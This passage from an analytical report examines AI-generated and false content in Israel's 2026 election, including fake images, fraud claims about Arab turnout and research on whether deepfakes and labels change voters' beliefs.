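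| Spoiled right-wing slips | No sign of it | Channel 14's report, Netanyahu | Hundreds of thousands of views | No, if the photograph was genuine |
| Ra'am's lorry full of cash | No sign of it | Anonymous Telegram channel | Channel had 123,000 followers | No, for a written rumour |
| Tarif's supposed instruction | No sign of it | "Meluchadim News" on X | Unclear | No, for a written rumour |
| Shiri Bibas's likeness | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Only if realistic and digitally made or altered |
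| Network linked to Iran | Unclear | Suspected Iranian operators | Unclear | Depends on the posts |
| "Illogical" Arab turnout | No sign of it | Yair Netanyahu and other government supporters | Unclear | No, for a written claim |

Only one of the seven items is definitely AI-made, but it had about two-thirds of the views. The label therefore has more support from the views than from the number of items. Views are the better measure of what people saw, but they depend heavily on Netanyahu's account. His posts about the crowd and the spoiled slips probably had nearly three-quarters of the total, which leaves well under a million views for everything else.

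The crowd post got several times as many views as the slips post, and its AI picture may have been part of the reason. But the posts also had different messages and probably went up at different times, and Cohen and Magal helped spread the crowd post. Two posts are too few to separate these causes. It seems safer to say that a false story spread widely on election day if the prime minister shared it, with or without AI.

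Both posts also drew on Channel 14. Persico (2026), in *"The Seventh Eye" Investigation*, counted hundreds of cases in which television channels gave a platform to false election narratives in June and July. Channel 14 accounted for more than half, though channels that did not support Netanyahu also had some. The Seventh Eye is a harsh critic of Netanyahu and often calls him "the accused prime minister", so his supporters are unlikely to accept its judgement of what counts as false. Still, the same pattern appeared on election day, when a television channel supplied the story and a politician gave it a much larger audience.

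### Fraud claims after the polls closed

In August, The Seventh Eye warned that the most dangerous moment might come after voting ended, and urged Israel to prepare a plan for the following 72 hours. On election day, it argued that Channel 14 had spent months preparing its audience for a false story about a stolen election, partly by undermining trust in the Committee and its chairman, and that Netanyahu was now bringing that campaign to its peak.

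By the next day, FakeReporter was warning about claims that turnout at polling stations in Arab towns was "illogical". Government supporters said the turnout proved forgery, bribery or foreign interference. FakeReporter named Netanyahu's son Yair as one of the biggest spreaders of these claims.

High turnout is weak evidence of any of those things. Turnout in Arab towns was close to that of the rest of the country, and it had been even higher in 1996. An extreme figure at one polling station could justify checking its records, but the percentage alone can't show whether anyone paid the voters. Netanyahu's side also used high turnout against Arab citizens both before and after the polls closed, first as a warning and then as a sign of fraud.

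A short phone video from Rahat shows how this worked without any AI. It was filmed in the yard of the al-Hikma school, and all it shows is a white plastic table, a few young men sitting beside it and a sheikh in a white robe standing behind them. Zomer (2026), in an article for the Israeli investigative site HaMakom whose title begins *שלוש פעמים* ("Three times"), traced how the same video acquired three different stories:

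- On 29 October Channel 14 broadcast it with a witness who said a man with a gun had offered two people 400 shekels each to vote for Ra'am. The channel said the material came from observers sent by Likud and the Religious Zionist Party.
- On 1 November Ad Kan, a right-wing organisation, presented it as the testimony of a polling committee member. The payment was now for voting for the Joint List, partly in fuel cards, and the man with the gun had become one of 50 Bedouin facing two Jews.
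- Channel 14 later gave an episode the title "They offered me 600 shekels to vote for Ra'am or the Joint List".

In the Rahat bribery story, the party, the sum and the witness's role all changed within a week, and the video shows no money changing hands. Witnesses often get details wrong, so someone may still have offered a bribe. The problem was what people said the video showed, which an AI detector would not have caught because the video itself was genuine.

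Hostility towards Arabs on X also grew after the vote. According to FakeReporter figures that Zomer cites, there were 9,069 anti-Arab mentions two days after the election, 428% more than on election day, which implies about 1,700 on election day. Channel 14 broadcast the Rahat video on the day of the higher count, but by then Israelis also knew that the Arab parties would hold the balance of power in the Knesset, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the video.

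In November a report claimed that the "stolen election" campaign against Arab citizens had begun in Netanyahu's office, which had brought in the police and the Shin Bet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'Draconian, pure racism'*. If true, this would mean that the prime minister had used state agencies to support his own party's story. The Committee had already said that a Shin Bet investigation would not affect the results, but the Palestine News Network reported later that month that Netanyahu was still questioning the integrity of the vote.

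### How this compares with Channel 4's account

Kennedy wrote too early on election day to cover most of this, but FakeReporter's findings support much of her article. She used Netanyahu's X feed as her main example of AI campaigning, and the most-viewed fake on FakeReporter's list spread there. She also described clips that presented a vote for Eisenkot as a vote for Arab politicians, and the Sakhnin picture appealed to the same fear.

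The Sakhnin picture supports Kennedy's claim that it was often hard to tell real posts from unreal ones better than her own examples do. She quotes Ifigenia Moutzi on why the *Grand Theft Auto* parody didn't depend on viewers believing it, but the Sakhnin picture did, because it was supposed to show what was happening at that moment.

The two accounts differ more on how much AI mattered. By calling all AI content "deepfakes", Kennedy made the technology seem like the main source of deception. FakeReporter started with false stories, however they were made, and most of those it found didn't seem to involve AI. A count of AI content would include Netanyahu's harmless picture for the Abraham Accords and leave out the lie about Sheikh Tarif.

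Kennedy also wrote that election fraud "can be investigated and overturned", whereas AI interference is almost impossible to prove. She was probably thinking of AI's effect on votes, and she has a point there. But the AI picture itself was easier to disprove than the fraud stories. The Joint List challenged it within hours, and FakeReporter identified it as fake by the next day. The fraud stories continued for weeks after the Committee had answered the one about spoiled slips, because there was always another polling station or witness to argue about.

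After the election, Netanyahu's supporters were being asked to distrust the Committee's count but trust a phone video that showed very little. This differs from Sharon Haleva-Amir's fear that people would end up believing nothing. AI may make such selective distrust worse, but people can claim an election was stolen without using AI.

Kennedy put chatbots near the top of her article, but they aren't among FakeReporter's main findings. A watchdog couldn't have seen people's private conversations with them.

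Messaging apps are a similar blind spot for journalists and watchdogs. According to IWPR, 65% of Israelis use Telegram, and some popular channels passed half a million subscribers during the war of February 2026. FakeReporter can read public channels, but once someone forwards the lorry story to a family WhatsApp group, outsiders can't count how many relatives read it or how many took it seriously.

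## Did AI change how people voted?

AI may have changed some people's votes, but nobody has shown that it did. To change a vote, an AI-generated clip has to reach a person, get a reaction, change their mind and still influence them when they vote. In Israel there is plenty of evidence about what people saw, some about how they reacted, and almost none about whether they changed their minds or votes.

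One deepfake from the campaign fooled some people, but the evidence doesn't show how many, or whether it changed any votes. In it, the veteran Middle East commentator Ehud Yaari seemed to praise Netanyahu. FakeReporter found that copies had more than 250,000 views, 7,000 likes and 2,000 shares, according to Blizovsky, and many commenters treated the video as real. But people who comment aren't typical of those who watch, and the video got only about three likes for every hundred views. Viewers who already planned to vote Likud could also have believed it without changing their vote.

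### Why likes don't measure persuasion

Ifigenia Moutzi's analysis for Channel 4 examined reactions to Israeli election posts from the start of October. According to Kennedy, she found that AI content got nearly three times as many likes as other posts. It is unclear how many posts she examined, on which platforms, or how she identified the AI content.

People mostly like posts they already agree with. A Likud supporter who likes the *Grand Theft Auto* parody of Eisenkot was probably never going to vote for him. Some likes come from people abroad, who can't vote, or from fake accounts. A clip can also persuade someone who would never publicly like it.

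The comparison may also say more about who posts AI content than about AI. Netanyahu has a huge following and used AI more often than most politicians. Suppose one very popular account and many small ones publish 1,000 posts between them, and AI makes no difference to how many likes a post gets:

| | AI posts | Other posts | Likes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| One popular account | 30 | 70 | 15,000 |
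| All other accounts | 72 | 828 | 500 |

The AI posts average about 4,800 likes, nearly three times the others' average of about 1,600. The gap appears only because the popular account publishes a larger share of the AI posts. Moutzi may have corrected for this by comparing each account's AI posts with its own ordinary ones, but Kennedy doesn't mention any such correction.

AI posts may also get more likes because of their format. All the AI content the Open University project had reported by August was video or images, while ordinary posts include plain text. If videos get more likes than text, AI posts would get more likes than ordinary ones even if voters didn't care how they were made. A fairer test would compare AI videos with ordinary videos from the same account.

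After the vote, Einhorn reported in Globes that those who published the most AI content didn't always get the most attention. This doesn't contradict Moutzi, because a party can publish a lot of AI content that nobody notices even if the average AI post does well. Einhorn's claim would also be true if those who published the most usually did get the most attention, with only a few exceptions.

### Can a fake video change someone's mind?

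Experiments can show a fake's effect better than likes can, because researchers choose at random who sees it. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran such an experiment with 5,750 Americans in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). Some saw a deepfake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, while others got the same story as text or audio. The video convinced nearly half of its viewers that the scandal had happened, but the text and audio were about as convincing.

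People can believe a fake without changing their opinion of a party. Tom Dobber and colleagues showed this in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), an experiment with 278 people in the Netherlands. Their deepfake showed a leading Christian Democrat making a tasteless joke about the crucifixion. People who watched it thought less of him, but their opinion of his party stayed about the same. The difference matters in Israel because people vote for a party's list, although many choose one because of its leader.

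In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,609 Americans either genuine videos or written versions of the same messages. People were more likely to believe that something had happened if they saw it on video, but video was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes. These effects were much smaller than in Channel 4's 2024 experiment, in which nearly all of about 25 voters chose the side the fakes favoured.

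Most of the famous Israeli clips weren't presented as real events, so ordinary adverts may be a better comparison. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 adverts from the 2016 American presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, an advert changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

Such a small effect could still matter in Israel, where one seat takes about 0.8% of the vote and Eisenkot's plan for a government depended on a margin of 47 to 46. It would be almost impossible to detect with an ordinary poll, whose margin of error is several times larger. But the estimate comes from asking people soon after they watched an advert. In a campaign, the effect fades and the other side's adverts work against it.

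Support for including Arab parties in government was also falling before Likud's clips appeared. Among Jewish Israelis, it had dropped from about 36% before 7 October to 27%, according to The Forward. That gave Likud a reason to make the clips. If support fell further during the campaign, the clips could be one cause, but the earlier trend might have continued without them.

### Do labels undo the effect?

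Labels help somewhat. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect of labelling it as AI-generated.

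Israel's notices could make voters doubt true material in the same way. For example, a voter might reject a real interview because it has AI graphics.

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky studied a stronger warning in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three experiments with several hundred people in total, participants watched fake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many who were warned that the particular video was fake still relied on the confession when judging the person, including some who believed the warning.

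This supports what the Central Elections Committee told Kennedy, that labelled fakes can still leave a lasting impression. The political scientist Sarah Kreps similarly said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people who see a public figure doing something bad may still feel negatively about that person afterwards.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with the notices Israel introduced in July. Those notices should work better than the one on Smotrich's video of Eisenkot because they stay on screen throughout a video. Ynet reported that Smotrich's notice came at the end, so viewers would have watched the invented meeting before they could learn it was AI-made.

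### "We will not be able to know"

Sharon Haleva-Amir, who teaches communications at Reichman University, doubts that anyone can ever settle the question. She told Kennedy that people might look back and call the election perfectly fine, but that "we can never be sure anymore" because "these things are opaque". Her argument is about what she calls the "algorithmic political era", so it covers the systems that choose what people see as well as the clips.

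She is right about a lot of this. Two neighbours can have completely different feeds, and neither knows why a particular clip reached them. Asking them whether AI influenced them wouldn't help much. Krekó and colleagues found that Hungarians tended to overestimate their own ability to recognise AI fakes while doubting everyone else's. But researchers could measure some of the effects:

| Possible effect | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
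|---|---|---|
| One clip changes opinions of a candidate | Show it to a random half of a group | People watch more attentively in a study |
| Months of clips change opinions | Interview the same voters repeatedly and record what their feeds contain | Those who see the most clips may have had different views from the start |
| A platform promotes AI content | Change the ranking for random users | Only the company can do it |
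| An election-day fake changes turnout | Compare turnout by hour in different towns | Nobody knows who saw the fake |
| A chatbot changes someone's vote | Ask voters to share their conversations | Volunteers may be unusual |
| AI changes who wins | No direct way | The election happens only once |

A large study of this kind was done before the 2020 American election, when Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to study about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users. They paid some of them to leave the platform for six weeks and compared them with people who left for only one. Staying away had almost no effect on turnout or on how people rated the candidates. That is reassuring about social media as a whole, but the study took place before convincing AI video existed, and a few people could have been affected more than the average.

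Blizovsky also lists controlled experiments, repeated surveys and data on behaviour as evidence that could show an effect. Researchers can still gather some of this for the 2026 election, for example by showing the clips to new participants, but it is too late to interview voters before they saw the clips. Haleva-Amir's claim that we can never know the overall effect is therefore probably right for this election, but it is too strong for the next one if researchers start early and the platforms cooperate.

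Her other argument is that people who can't tell real material from generated material end up believing nothing. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found some support for this in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020). They showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake was more likely to leave viewers unsure than to fool them, and unsure viewers trusted news on social media less.

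According to Axios, Kreps thinks this could get worse because constant vigilance is tiring, and people may begin to assume that everything is fake until someone proves otherwise. A British study from October 2026 also fits the argument. According to Blizovsky, the researchers examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items and judged that more than four in five could help to erode trust in information. They were assessing the risk, though, and didn't measure anyone's trust.

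Trusting news on social media less also doesn't mean believing nothing, and it may be sensible when the prime minister is sharing content that shows a fake crowd. The Israeli evidence points more towards people believing whatever suits their side, as with the fraud stories after the vote.

### Did anyone collect a liar's dividend?

The liar's dividend works because people know that AI can fake recordings, which gives supporters a plausible reason to believe a politician who disowns a genuine one. The politician doesn't have to prove the recording is fake, as long as enough people remain unsure.

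Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real political scandals and then saw different responses from the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent, but it worked mainly against written reports and did little against video. It didn't lower people's general trust in the media, which is evidence against Haleva-Amir's fear. As convincing fake video becomes more common, denials of real video may start to work better.

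No Israeli politician seems to have been caught doing this during the campaign. The closest case involved the singer Ofer Levi, who posted a video on election morning calling supporters of the left terrorists and saying it was a duty to execute them, according to Mako. Police questioned him that day on suspicion of incitement. According to *‘Execute left-wing voters’* (Cohen, 2026), Levi denied making the statements, wrote that the video "was edited using AI tools" and warned that anyone who published it risked a lawsuit.

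But Levi implicated himself under questioning, according to ynet. On 29 October a Tel Aviv court banned him from using the internet until the following Tuesday. The police had asked for 15 days.

The excuse therefore did little to help him with the police, though some fans may have accepted it. His threat to sue could also have discouraged people who had never believed him from sharing the video. Someone who isn't sure whether a video is real has a good reason not to share it if they might have to defend it in court.

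Netanyahu had faced the same kind of doubt in March, when people online claimed that he was dead and that a televised speech was an AI fake, because a still frame seemed to show him with six fingers. Loreben Tuquero of the fact-checking site PolitiFact found that he had five. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler used the rumour to explain the liar's dividend to The Jerusalem Post, but it isn't quite an example of that, because no one was trying to escape blame. It does show how easily people can dismiss real footage, even when the person in it has good reason to prove that it's genuine.

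### What the polls and the result can show

Voters and journalists naturally look to the result for signs of an AI effect. Two days before the vote, the Dominican Republic Post reported that the blocs were close in the polls. Netanyahu's bloc finished five seats ahead of Eisenkot's but well short of a majority, and the Arab parties did much better than expected. In a Maariv column, Yoram Dori wrote that the pollsters' forecasts had been shattered again.

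The blog Jewlicious was more positive about its own forecast, reporting in *Israel Election Results* (2026) that it had got Netanyahu's 53 seats exactly right but missed the Arab surge. Having the correct number for Netanyahu before election day is weaker evidence against a late AI effect on the right than it seems, because the extra seats for Arab parties had to come from other parties.

If the forecast gave the Arab parties 11 seats, Netanyahu's 53 would have been 49% of the other 109. He actually won 53 of the 101 seats that didn't go to Arab parties, or 52%. His bloc would therefore have done better against the Jewish opposition than forecast, and the Arab surge would have hidden this.

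Netanyahu's warnings about Arab turnout could have caused such a shift by bringing out right-wing voters. But the polls may have underestimated the right all along, or some voters may have decided late for other reasons. Even if the warnings worked, many were made without AI, so the shift wouldn't show that the picture from Sakhnin mattered.

Likud's result is also weak evidence of AI's effect on voters. Likud used the most AI and finished first, but it had also been the largest party before the election. Yashar went from no seats to 21 after publishing only 38 AI items by mid-August. The new Knesset has only 11 parties, and they also differed in their leaders, voters and budgets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of AI.

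Balf (2026), in *Pre-Election and Post-Elections Comparison*, found that most Jewish voters voted much as they had in past elections. This makes it less likely that AI had a large effect, but doesn't rule it out. AI clips could have pushed voters in opposite directions and cancelled each other out, and may have kept some voters from leaving a party.

The biggest change was the rise in Arab turnout. The fake crowd could still have discouraged a few Arab voters without anyone noticing. Likud's clips may have helped to raise turnout by insulting Arab voters, which would be an effect of AI, but the opposite of the one Likud wanted.

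But Arab citizens had stronger reasons to vote, and they encountered much the same message without AI. To find out whether AI added anything, researchers would have to show some people the clip of Bennett and Lapid taking off their masks, give others the same accusation in plain text, and compare how many in each group intended to vote.
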